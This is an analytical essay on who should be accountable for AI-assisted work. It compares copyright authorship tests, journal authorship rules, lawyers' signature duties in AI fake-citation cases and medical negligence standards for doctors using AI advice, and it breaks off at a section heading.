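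### Authorship by arrangement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom inherited the EU standard and applies it to works that people make with AI's help. Works that a computer generates without a human author fall under a separate rule and are protected for 50 years. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, their author is whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". For a general-purpose AI system, this will usually be the person who entered the prompt, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

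Section 9(3) therefore assigns authorship by role. Someone who typed a single line and accepted the first picture can qualify as easily as someone who spent weeks on revisions, because the test does not measure how much either person controlled the result. This is closer to a rule of accountability than the other tests are, since it assigns an author to a work that would otherwise have none. It can still be hard to decide who fills the role. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), a dispute about a computer pool game, the High Court held that the game's designer, not the player pressing the buttons, had made the necessary arrangements for the images on screen.

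The rule may also be impossible to satisfy, because it applies only to original works, and judges now define originality by an author's creative choices and "personal touch". A work without a human author seems unable to have either. The UK government doubts that a court would go so far as to say the rule can never apply, because Parliament plainly meant the rule to have some effect, but no case has settled what would count as an original work by a machine. India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have similar rules, which are also largely untested.

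Ministers introduced the provision to encourage investment in AI when computer-generated works were expensive to make. They are now cheap to make, and the government found little evidence that anyone relies on the protection. In its online survey, 78 per cent of those who answered the relevant question opposed keeping it, although many of them came from the creative industries. In March 2026 the government proposed to remove it unless evidence of its value emerged, while continuing to protect AI-assisted works. The proposal has not changed the law. In October a parliamentary committee chair wrote, in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it would take on the subject, and that it was unclear which minister was responsible.

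In all four places, the person who claims copyright generally has to prove her case. The Beijing court has been the most specific about what evidence she needs. In Japan and the United Kingdom, the burden follows from the ordinary rules of civil litigation.

| Place | What counts | What does not | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Choosing models, prompts and settings, then revising and selecting, if this shows personal expression | Mechanical results; a simulation that does not reproduce the original process | The claimant, with evidence of the creative process |
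| Japan | Detailed creative instructions; revising them in response to outputs; creative edits, for the edited parts | Prompts that supply only ideas; the number of attempts or selection alone | The claimant |
| European Union, as applied in Munich | Free and creative choices that dominate the output | Effort; open-ended instructions; selection alone | The claimant |
| United Kingdom | Human creative choices or, under section 9(3), making the necessary arrangements | For section 9(3), the degree of creative control is irrelevant | The claimant |

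## The case for tying accountability to authorship

Suppose a benefits office stops a woman's payments because software has flagged her claim as probable fraud. A caseworker had typed in her income, a manager had set the software to treat a missing payslip as a warning sign, and an official clicked "approve" on her case and sixty others that morning. If people should answer for the parts of an outcome that they determined, accountability depends on what caused the flag. The caseworker answers for it if the income was mistyped, and the manager does if the payslip rule triggered it. In either case, the official answers for very little because they added only a click.

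This contribution view has advantages unrelated to copyright. It directs investigators to whoever could have prevented the error and can prevent the next one. It avoids blaming someone just for being the last to handle the case, and it can apply to people who never saw the case, such as a programmer whose design choices decided its outcome.

Nobody seems to have defended applying the whole copyright test to decisions like this one. The argument for doing so therefore has to be reconstructed from claims that lawyers and journal editors have defended separately, without benefits offices in mind.

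### Authors as causes

Balganesh (2017), in *Causing Copyright*, argues that US copyright law already contains a theory of who caused a work, although courts hide it behind other doctrines. The article proposes making that theory explicit through a two-step test modelled on negligence law. A court would first ask whether the work would have existed without the claimant. The owner of a private beach cannot claim a pattern the waves leave in the sand, even if she cleans the beach regularly, because the pattern would have appeared anyway. Where several causes overlap, the court would ask whether the claimant's part was necessary to some set of actual conditions sufficient to produce the work.

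The court would then decide whether that causal role matters enough, given the law's purpose. In negligence, this step protects a computer manufacturer whose customer is hurt in a car accident on the way to the repair shop. The customer would not have been on the road if the computer had worked, but few people would blame the manufacturer for the crash. In copyright, this step would exclude people who had too little control over how the expression came about, and people whose part was too small to justify the reward, such as a camera operator who claims authorship of a whole film.

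The link between authorship and accountability comes from Balganesh, whose article borrows an idea from the legal philosopher Tony Honoré: everyday morality gives people credit for the good outcomes of their actions and discredit for the bad ones. Copyright builds on the credit, and tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, builds on the discredit. If so, authors and wrongdoers are alike in an important way, because the law treats an outcome as theirs.

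Ginsburg and Budiardjo argue in *Authors and Machines* that an author must conceive the work, by forming a detailed creative plan, and must either execute the plan or control how others execute it. They compare *Lindsay v. R.M.S. Titanic* (1999) with *Geshwind v. Garrick* (1990). In *Lindsay*, a director had planned the lighting and camera angles for a film of the wreck, and the court accepted that he could be the author of the footage even though he had not dived to shoot it. In *Geshwind*, a producer supplied a map for an animated flight over Japan, kept the right to approve the result and suggested changes. He was not the animation's author, because the animator worked without him and ignored some of his suggestions.

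On this theory, the official who clicked "approve" resembles the producer. Ginsburg and Budiardjo also hold that when a machine makes a work at the push of a button, the output may reflect the designer's creative choices rather than the user's. Someone who applied this to the benefits office would hold the people who built and set up the software accountable, rather than the official.

The parallel with tort law gives only limited support for tying accountability to authorship. It gives the two the same structure, but the second step depends on the purpose of the law, so the amount of control required can differ. Balganesh requires control partly because copyright is an incentive, and the prospect of a reward is unlikely to have influenced a result that came about by luck. That reason does not apply to harm, because people ought to take care even with risks they only partly control. In one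 of the article's examples, an artist knocks over her paints and leaves a pleasing pattern on a canvas that belongs to someone else. She may have had too little control to be the author of the pattern, but she may still owe the owner a new canvas.

### What scientific authors must answer for

Scientific publishing already ties credit to accountability. In *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets four conditions, all of which an author must meet. An author must have contributed substantially to the design of the study or to its data, must have drafted the paper or reviewed it critically, and must have approved the final version. She must also agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means making sure that any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part of it is properly investigated.

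The last condition excludes AI systems. A publisher's policy adapted from these rules, Longwoods' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, denies AI tools authorship because they "cannot be responsible" for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The committee added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026, and according to Enago's *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations*, it kept the ban on AI authors and still holds human authors fully responsible. In the copyright cases, the question was whether a human had shaped the work. The editors' reason, that nobody could hold an AI system to account, would apply even if the system had analysed all the data and written every paragraph.

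These rules only partly fit the contribution view. A researcher who contributes becomes an author only if she also agrees to answer for the work, and she then answers for the whole paper, including a colleague's statistics. She can meet the drafting condition by reviewing a text critically, whereas under US copyright law, approving someone else's text does not make a person its author. Like the Chinese rule on works made by organisations, the criteria presuppose accountability, so they cannot be used to determine who is accountable when everyone declines responsibility. Still, the editors have shown that a profession can refuse credit to people who will not answer for the work.

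STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted a more direct check: each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the STOC 2027 program committee (2026) observes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but their submissions are public and carry their names. The committee is not trying to measure how much of a proof the authors found, so a researcher could make a good video about a proof that came entirely from an AI system, as long as she understood it.

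Understanding may also be a better test than authorship for decisions. The woman who lost her payments has little interest in who first composed the reasoning, but she needs somebody who can give and defend it. The weakness of such a check is that an official can study the file after a complaint arrives and explain the decision fluently, even if she didn't understand it when she approved it.

### Too little control to own a picture, enough to infringe

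A further argument is that consistency might require a single threshold for credit and liability. Suppose a user prompts an image generator and it returns a picture that infringes an artist's copyright. In the U.S. Copyright Office's view, prompts alone give the user too little control to be the picture's author. If a court nevertheless held the user liable for the infringement, the law would seem to treat the user as the picture's maker when assigning liability but not when granting copyright.

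Parts of this argument appear in the literature, but the argument itself does not. Burk (2020), in *Thirty Six Views of Copyright Authorship by Jackson Pollock*, holds that causation, intent and volition define authorship. He says lawyers have discussed these concepts in connection with infringement but have paid surprisingly little attention to them as conditions of authorship. Balganesh similarly complains that courts treat causation as integral to infringement but rarely ask who caused the work to exist.

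Neither writer needs the two thresholds to match, and they should differ because copying, unlike authorship, takes no creativity. Someone who photocopies a novel infringes its copyright without creating anything. This example also shows that pressing a button once can be enough for liability, so an official cannot assume that her click was too small to count.

A narrower version of the argument still holds: people deserve more blame when they determined the specific thing that someone is complaining about. Imagine that one user asks an AI for a famous cartoon mouse by name, while another asks for a cheerful mouse in shorts and gets the same character. US law does not generally excuse people for copying unknowingly, so both might be liable. But it would be unfair to blame them equally, because only the first user determined the feature that infringes.

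The contribution view improves if an investigator asks who determined the feature that made a decision wrong, instead of whether a person shaped enough of the whole decision to be its author. If a caseworker typed the wrong income, it does not matter that he determined nothing else in the file.

### Dividing a decision among contributors

Copyright can also divide a work, because an applicant may claim her own part and disclaim the rest. In *Reconstructing Originality in Human–AI Collaboration under US Copyright Law*, Guan proposes looking for human authorship in four places: conception (the specific constraints a person set), orchestration (the documented steps by which she steered the system), curation (her selection and arrangement of outputs), and inscription (her edits to the final form). A contribution counts only if it is perceptible in the work and supported by records.

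Guan developed this list partly out of dissatisfaction with the theories of causation and control. An artist may claim a vision that has no demonstrable link to the finished picture. A causal test may come down to intuition unless someone specifies which choices count and where to look for them.

Guan's list is meant for copyright registration, but it is easy to adapt. In the benefits office, the manager who chose the warning signs did the conception, and whoever decided how cases move from the software to the officials did the orchestration. An official who chooses which flags to pursue does the curation, and the person who writes the letter to the claimant does the inscription. An investigator could check each of these contributions in turn to see whether it introduced the mistake. She would need the records Guan asks for, and she would have to drop the requirement that each contribution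 be perceptible in the result, because a letter that stops someone's payments may show no trace of the payslip rule.

### Where decisions differ from pictures

Artists gain by overstating their part in a work. Cooper argues in *The AI Authorship Distraction* that denying copyright to AI-assisted works encourages artists to conceal their use of AI, which nobody can reliably audit. After a wrong decision, people are tempted to exaggerate the AI's part instead. Tying accountability to contribution would also change how people behave beforehand. If an official is less likely to be held accountable the less she contributes to a decision, she has a reason to stop reading the files.

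The best reply is that the law could presume the official determined the decision unless she can show where the error came from, and could count a skipped check as a contribution if checking was her job. Cooper thinks it is impractical for artists to record every use of an AI tool, and unfair for them to lose their rights if they don't. A benefits office could keep such records more easily, since its software can log every input and click. This reply would probably remove the temptation to skip checks, but it changes the basis for accountability. An official who approved a case without reading it would be accountable because her post gave her a duty to read it, regardless of how much of the decision she shaped.

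A picture that falls below the threshold has no author and is free for everyone to use, and Ginsburg and Budiardjo warn against assuming that society would lose the benefits of AI if such works had no protection. But a wrong decision without an author still has a victim, and their account of joint works shows how easily that victim could have nobody to pursue. US law recognises people as joint authors only if they intended to merge their contributions when they made them. If a programmer and a user who have never met each supply part of an output, and neither did enough alone to be its author, the work may have no author. Under the same rule for decisions, the victim could be left with nobody to hold accountable precisely because so many people had contributed.

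A defender of the contribution view can answer that contribution should settle who deserves blame, while the organisation pays compensation whether or not anyone is to blame. Copyright offers a model for this. In the United States, an employer counts as the author of work its employees create as part of their jobs, and Blaszczyk, in *Posthuman Copyright*, cites corporate authorship as evidence that the law is less devoted to human authors than its defenders claim. By analogy, the benefits office would be the "author" of its staff's decisions. This is a good answer, but it gives up the claim that contribution decides every question of accountability.

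Copyright's low threshold also does not measure quality, since, as Guan points out, originality does not depend on novelty or artistic merit. Blaszczyk considers the threshold for human authorship so low that the requirement may be mere rhetoric. A caseworker who weighed the evidence and one who followed a prejudice would both have determined their decisions, so an authorship test would not distinguish between them. Creativity is also the wrong criterion, because an official who applies a strict rule exactly as written makes no free and creative choices, but the decision may be entirely hers.

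A defender of the authorship test can point to negligence law, which separates causing harm from failing to take proper care. An authorship test could replace only the causal part, so the defender would need a second test to tell the careful caseworker from the prejudiced one. The defender would also have to replace the creativity requirement with something like making a difference to the outcome. That repair is sensible, but it removes most of what is distinctive about copyright, leaving the requirement of control and the practice of examining a result part by part.

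Even that practice is in doubt when the result is a single yes or no. Mukherjee and Chang think that human and machine contributions are often impossible to separate. In their example, a user asks a system for a report on climate change, and the system shifts the focus by itself from the costs of prevention to the ethics of adaptation. The user's next request responds to the new focus, and the system responds to that request. Mukherjee and Chang reject Ginsburg and Budiardjo's picture of a computer that faithfully follows its programmers' instructions, because current systems learn much of their behaviour from data and feedback.

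But an outcome can have several causes even when it can't be divided into a part for each. Balganesh imagines two artists who paint one canvas together until nobody can distinguish their contributions. Both caused the painting, even if they contributed unequally, and a court could account for that inequality when dividing the money. Blame and compensation could be divided the same way.

A yes-or-no decision can also have separable reasons. The benefits office could run the woman's claim through the software twice more, once with the correct income and once without the payslip rule. If each change removes the flag on its own, both errors were needed to produce it, and the caseworker and the manager both contributed to the mistake. If the flag disappears only when both changes are made together, each error was enough by itself. The caseworker and the manager can then each truthfully say that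 the flag would have appeared without their mistake. The simple test of whether the outcome would have happened anyway would excuse them both, but the necessary-element test would not, because each error completes a set of conditions that was enough to raise the flag.

Such an experiment works only if the office has kept the version of the software it used, and it becomes less reliable if the software gives different answers to the same question. It also identifies the inputs that mattered but does not show whether anyone should have known better. Still, the lack of separable parts is a smaller obstacle than it seems for a fraud flag built from a few recorded inputs, though it may be insurmountable for a long exchange of the kind Mukherjee and Chang describe.

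### Conceiving an invention

Patent law offers a closer comparison in one respect, because an invention has to work. Stephen Thaler tried to have an AI system recognised as the author of a picture, and later tried to have one recognised as an inventor, but lost both cases. Cook, in *Human Authorship and Inventorship in the AI Era*, compares the two rulings and explains that an inventor must be a natural person who conceived the invention. Conception means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Other people can then build it for the inventor, whereas an author must also control how others carry out her plan.

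In 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office told applicants that a person must have contributed significantly to an AI-assisted invention, a standard it borrowed from the rules on joint inventors. It withdrew that guidance in November 2025. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and applies the ordinary test of conception to the person who used them. The rules on joint inventors now apply only where more than one person was involved, so examiners do not have to weigh a person's contribution against the machine's.

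The patent test, if applied to decisions, would depend on what the official had in mind. If she approved the fraud flag without knowing what had raised it, she had no complete idea of the decision and did not conceive it. She arguably did conceive it if she had read the file, understood the grounds and could have defended them, even though the software suggested the answer first. This test is close to what the STOC committee wants from its authors, and it suits decisions better than one that looks for creative choices. But inventors have a strong reason to understand their inventions because they want their patents, while an official could avoid accountability under this test just by not understanding the file.

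## Lawyers answer for what they sign

A lawyer who signs a court document answers for all of it, even if she hasn't read it or a colleague, a client or an AI system wrote part of it. This is the clearest case of the second view, that accountability comes from holding a role or adopting an output, whatever the person contributed. Courts treat a lawyer's approval as a promise that she has checked the document, whereas approving a finished work does not make someone its author under copyright law.

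### What the signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, requires at least one lawyer to sign every written motion in US federal courts. People without a lawyer sign for themselves. The judge must strike a paper that stays unsigned.

Under Rule 11(b), the signer certifies that she has no improper purpose, such as harassing the other side. She also certifies that the legal arguments rest on existing law or a nonfrivolous argument for changing it, that the factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after further investigation, and that there is a basis for denying the other side's claims. A lawyer makes the same certification by filing a paper or relying on it later in argument, so she cannot escape it by getting a colleague to sign. Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02*, a state counterpart, also lists signing,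 filing and later reliance.

The certification covers what the lawyer knows and believes after an inquiry that was reasonable in the circumstances. A lawyer who inquired properly and was still wrong has not broken the rule, but honest belief without an inquiry is no defence. In *Business Guides* (1991), a company had signed papers accusing a competitor of infringing its copyright. According to Justia's summary, the trial judge found that the accusation had no basis in fact and penalised the company, and the Supreme Court upheld the penalty. Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that many lawyers nevertheless sign without considering what the act means.

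The American Bar Association, the largest professional body for US lawyers, applied existing professional duties to generative AI (GAI) in its Formal Opinion 512 (2024). The duty of competence requires a lawyer to have a reasonable understanding of what her AI tool can and cannot do. The duty of candour requires her to check its output before giving it to a court and to correct any false statement she has already made. The duty of supervision requires managers to set clear policies on AI and make sure that their staff follow them. Under the opinion, how much checking a lawyer must do "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task" (quoted by Vaquill, a legal data company, 2026). She remains responsible for the work however much she checks.

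*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) made these duties famous. A New York lawyer researched a passenger's claim against an airline with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. He was not admitted to practise in the federal court, so a colleague signed the brief without reading any of the cases. When Judge Kevin Castel ordered them to produce the decisions, the first lawyer went back to ChatGPT for the text. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his statement that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". A brief that relies on an invented case therefore breaks the promise about legal arguments in Rule 11(b).

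### Relying on someone else's work

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers from one firm, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. Only one had used ChatGPT, adding citations from it to two motions without checking them. Another had drafted and filed the motions, trusting his colleague's additions. The third led their practice group and had not verified the citations, although his name was on the motions.

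The English High Court reached a similar position in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which covers two cases. In one, a barrister acting for a homeless man signed a document citing five decisions that did not exist. The solicitor who had instructed her ran a small law centre, which did not check the citations of the specialist barristers it used. When the council's lawyers wrote that they could not find the cases, he approved a reply she had drafted, which called the mistakes "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. The High Court then referred the barrister and the solicitor to their regulators. It asked the solicitor's regulator to consider how he had responded to the warning and whether he had made sure that the barrister was competent.

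In the other case, a man named Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from a bank. He did his own legal research, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor used it without checking it. Of the 45 citations that reached the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge handling the claim. Al-Haroun accepted responsibility and tried to absolve his solicitor. The High Court referred the solicitor to his regulator anyway, because checking citations is a lawyer's job even if the client supplied them. On the contribution view, the client would have answered for most of the errors.

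The High Court looked beyond the name on a document to who had a professional duty to the court and had presented the material, or supervised someone who did. A paralegal had sent the reply about "cosmetic errors" and seemed to have written it. But after reading the law centre's internal emails, the court found that she had followed her supervisor's instructions and was not at fault in any way. In the other case, a barrister had reviewed Al-Haroun's material and advised against making the application, reportedly without mentioning that any citations were false. He also avoided a referral, partly because he had not put the material before the court.

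### From accountability to punishment

A lawyer who signs a document must answer for its errors, but the punishment depends largely on what she knew and did. In England, a lawyer who gives a court false material is in contempt only if she knew it was false or did not honestly believe it was true. The High Court thought that the barrister in *Ayinde* had either deliberately invented the citations or used AI and lied about it, and that either would justify starting contempt proceedings. It chose not to start them, partly because she was very junior and questions about her training and supervision remained unanswered.

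American judges pay close attention to how lawyers react when someone points out an error. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), a federal appeals court ordered lawyers to pay $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said that lesser penalties might have been enough if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they asked to correct the brief. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a lawyer in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* responded to a complaint about fabricated quotations by removing the quotation marks but leaving the false descriptions of the cases. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500 himself. It did not penalise the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

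The most severe penalties can also hurt people who signed nothing. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York federal judge who ended a case as a sanction for false AI citations, and later ordered the lawyer who filed them to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. When a judge ends a case because of a lawyer's conduct, the client loses the chance to have it decided on its merits. She may be able to sue her lawyer, but she hired him because she could not judge legal work herself.

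### Errors in judges' own orders

Judges also sign work that other people have drafted. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious mistakes. A securities ruling by Julien Neals in New Jersey misquoted earlier decisions and misstated their outcomes. An order by Henry Wingate in Mississippi, which temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools, named people who were not parties to the case. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released that October, the judges explained that an intern in Neals's chambers had broken his policy by using ChatGPT for research, and that one of Wingate's law clerks had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with a draft. Both rulings had gone out before the usual review.

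Rule 11 does not apply to judges, and neither paid a fine. They replaced or withdrew the rulings and tightened their procedures, and Wingate began requiring a second clerk to check each draft. The Administrative Office of the US Courts, which supports the federal judiciary, had issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025. It permits judges and their staff to use AI but warns against delegating core tasks such as deciding cases. Users should verify the output and are accountable for work they do with AI, and individual courts can set their own policies. English judges have had guidance since December 2023 that also tells them to check AI output before relying on it.

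A judge who signs a faulty order therefore has to explain and correct it but usually faces no penalty, even though an order, unlike a brief, binds people. One reason is that judges who feared personal penalties might decide cases less independently. The losing side can also appeal. But officials who make AI-assisted decisions resemble judges more than advocates, and many of the people they decide about would find an appeal difficult or expensive.

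### Why the source of the error does not matter

The signature rule works even if nobody can find out how an error arose, because lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, in which a lawyer had cited two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal. She denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief and could not explain where the cases had come from. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the court did not determine their origin, but it removed them from the brief and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel.

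The contribution view would have required the court to find out what the lawyer and any AI system had each done. The signature rule makes this unnecessary, because the lawyer who signed must always explain the error. But if she made a reasonable inquiry, she has kept her promise and is not to blame.

It is fair to hold a lawyer to this promise because she can refuse to sign and has the training to check. The barrister in *Ayinde* could have searched for her cases on a free government website. These reasons apply less well to people who represent themselves. They sign their own papers and account for most of the known cases of invented citations. In one tax appeal, a woman cited nine decisions that did not exist and told the tribunal she had not known about the websites that publish real ones. A caseworker who must approve sixty files in a morning has the training to check them but not the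 time. An employer could abuse a signature rule by appointing someone to sign decisions without giving that person the means to check them. The High Court tried to prevent this among lawyers by telling heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures against the misuse of AI, and warning that it would ask in future whether they had.

Adoption also cannot repair a document that is useful only because a particular person wrote it. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes a violent assault case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother and asked for a victim's statement that would achieve the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal left the four-year sentence in place but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement like this.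 Even if a witness agreed with every word of such a statement and signed it, it would not show the court how she would have described her experience.

### The number of invented citations

Since April 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin has kept a database of legal cases involving AI hallucinations, or false content invented by AI systems. It contained 2,334 cases when Robert (2026) profiled him on 23 November 2026 in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most are decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such content. Charlotin also includes some cases in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and he does not try to count every fake citation.

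The total includes many cases in which no lawyer was punished. In October, when the database had 2,184 cases, Vaquill found that 1,492 came from the United States. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. The database recorded a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587. Where it gave a sum of money, the median was $3,000 and the largest was more than $110,000. Lawyers make up a smaller share of cases in the United Kingdom than in the United States. Lee (2026), a barrister who keeps the *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally classes 18 per cent of its confirmed and suspected entries as involving lawyers, and 64 per cent as involving people without a lawyer.

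The number of new cases has fallen during 2026. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. The last figure will probably rise, because the quarter was unfinished and some decisions are added late. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, so at least 33 of the additions must have been older decisions. Still, the fall over the first three quarters is probably a real improvement, because lawyers appear to be using AI more. In a survey cited by Hicks, 96 per cent of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used it at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier.

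Sanctions may not explain much of the fall, which Charlotin attributes largely to better AI models and tools. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 invented legal citations at a rate of 6.57 per cent, worse than early versions of the older GPT-4o. Newer models also cited more cases per document, leaving more to check. These results are a reason for caution about Charlotin's explanation too, but GPT-5.1 is no longer a current model, so they may not hold for the tools that lawyers use now.

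The rise in cases before the fall is hard to reconcile with strong deterrence. By Vaquill's count, US cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023, the year of *Mata*, to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by October 2026. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Sanctions may have prevented many more errors, since AI use was growing quickly and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained no mistakes. But they can do little to deter people who represent themselves and have never heard of *Mata*.

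Some courts require an explicit promise in addition to the general one lawyers make by signing. Florida has changed its rules to require filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a rule on certifying AI use but declined to adopt it. A separate promise adds little to a lawyer's duties under Rule 11, but it might make her think about what she is signing.

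### Errors that a signer cannot look up

The signature rule suits invented citations because anyone can search for a case and find out whether it exists. Hicks distinguishes this error from others that take more work to detect. A lawyer has to read a real case to discover that it does not support the argument, and needs a specialised database to learn that a later court overturned it, but no database will reveal a weak argument. Hicks cites research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments that had appeared in earlier filings.

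If an AI-drafted brief leaves out an argument, a lawyer can check every sentence and find nothing wrong. To notice the omission, she has to work out how she would have argued the case, which is most of the work the AI system was supposed to save her. An official who approves a fraud flag has the same problem. She can compare the income on file with a payslip, but she has to consider the evidence herself to decide whether the claimant meant to deceive anyone.

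Other people are also less likely to find these errors. Opposing lawyers have good reason to expose an invented case, as they did in both *Mata* and *Ayinde*, but no reason to mention that a brief has left out its best argument. The client harmed by the omission may never learn of it. We therefore can't tell from the fall in Charlotin's figures whether AI is making legal strategy better or worse.

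Formal Opinion 512 partly addresses the problem by barring lawyers from leaving work that requires their personal judgment to an AI system alone. This is hard to enforce because the signature on a brief looks the same whether the lawyer exercised her own judgment or merely accepted the AI system's output. Rule 11 is little help, since it has lawyers certify that their arguments are not frivolous, and an overly cautious or badly chosen argument can easily meet that standard. The client's main remedy is to sue for negligence, in which case the court compares the lawyer's conduct with that of a reasonably competent lawyer.

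## Doctors are judged by what a competent doctor would have done

Patients who sue their doctors for negligence rely on the same comparison, and they must prove four things. Suppose a hospital's software recommends a dose of a blood thinner, a doctor prescribes it, and the patient has a serious bleed. She must first show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, which is easy because he was treating her. Second, she must show that he breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances. Third, she must show that the breach caused the bleed. She can't do that if she would have bled on the correct dose too. Fourth, she must show that the bleed harmed her.

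AI mainly complicates the second step. Courts usually learn the standard from other doctors, who testify as experts. Nobody has to work out how much of the decision came from the doctor. A doctor can be careless in calculating a dose himself, and can act properly in accepting the software's figure with one click if any competent colleague would have done the same. Accepting the figure is still his own act, so the experts can criticise it, for example by saying that a competent doctor would have checked the patient's kidneys first.

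Negligence law at first seems more lenient toward doctors than the signature rule is toward lawyers, because a doctor who acted reasonably owes no compensation even if the patient was badly hurt. The doctor who accepted the false alarm about cancer cells without knowing of the supplier's warning would probably win in court, since a competent colleague who had not received the warning would also have accepted the alarm.

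### Following or rejecting the AI's advice

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what this standard means for a doctor who receives advice from an AI system. There are eight cases, depending on whether the advice is right or wrong for the patient, whether it matches standard care or departs from it (for example, by recommending an unusually high dose), and whether the doctor follows or rejects it.

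| The AI's advice | Right or wrong for this patient | If the doctor follows it | If the doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | No harm, no liability | Harm and liability |
| Standard care | Wrong | Harm but no liability | No harm, no liability |
| Unusual care | Right | No harm, no liability | Harm but no liability |
| Unusual care | Wrong | Harm and liability | No harm, no liability |

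Only two of the eight cases lead to liability. In both, the doctor departed from standard care and this harmed the patient. The AI's accuracy affects whether the patient is harmed, but not whether the doctor was negligent. A doctor who gives the usual treatment is not liable, even if the AI recommended an unusual one that would have saved the patient. The results would be the same if the advice had come from a textbook, or if there had been no advice.

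The three law professors worried that this would lead doctors to use AI only to confirm what they already meant to do, according to MedTech Dive. Patients would then lose the benefit of AI in the cases where its advice is better than the profession's usual practice.

The choice is often less simple than it looks in the table. There may be several standard treatments, and a doctor does not breach her duty by choosing one accepted treatment over another. The table also fits treatment better than diagnosis, because software that marks a shadow on a scan as a tumour is not recommending standard or unusual care. The question is then what a competent radiologist would have concluded from the scan and the mark together, which is harder to answer if nobody can explain why the software marked the shadow. Sullivan and Schweikart (2019), in *Are Current Tort Liability Doctrines Adequate for Addressing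 Injury Caused by AI?*, single out such unexplained recommendations as a difficulty for the law. Juries may also apply the rule less neatly than law professors do, and researchers have tested this with mock trials.

### When using AI becomes normal care

Price and his co-authors expected that AI might eventually become part of the standard of care. If competent doctors came to follow a system's advice even when it was unusual, two results in the table would change. A doctor who rejected unusual advice that was right would become liable for the harm. A doctor who followed unusual advice that was wrong would probably not be liable, since her colleagues would have done the same. The law would then protect a doctor who added nothing to the decision but could hold her liable for using her own judgment, which is nearly the opposite of what the contribution view recommends.

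A doctor's liability depends heavily on whether the standard requires her to consult the AI or to follow its advice. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist quoted by MDedge, gives the example of software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. If using it became standard, a doctor who missed a clot without having used it could be at legal risk. That standard would only require her to consult the software, so she might still meet it if she ran the software, looked at the scan again and disagreed for good reasons, even if she turned out to be wrong. Following an AI's advice would not always be a defence either, because a competent doctor would notice a recommended dose that was ten times too high, even if her colleagues usually followed the advice.

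Courts have also occasionally refused to let the profession set its own standard. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), eye specialists had not tested a woman in her early thirties for glaucoma because the profession did not routinely test people under 40. Washington State's Supreme Court held them liable because the test was cheap and harmless and would have detected the disease. The decision was unusual and controversial, but a court that followed it could find a doctor negligent for not using a cheap and accurate AI system, even if most doctors had not yet adopted one.

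All this is largely a prediction from older law, because no reported American malpractice ruling up to 2026 appears to have settled how the standard of care applies to a doctor who followed or rejected an AI system's advice. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the courts have not decided who is responsible when an AI system renews a prescription, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". She also saw little evidence that many such claims were coming. The lack of rulings and claims doesn't show that AI has injured few patients, because most malpractice claims end without a judgment and a patient may never learn that software had a part in her treatment.

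### Software whose advice a doctor can check

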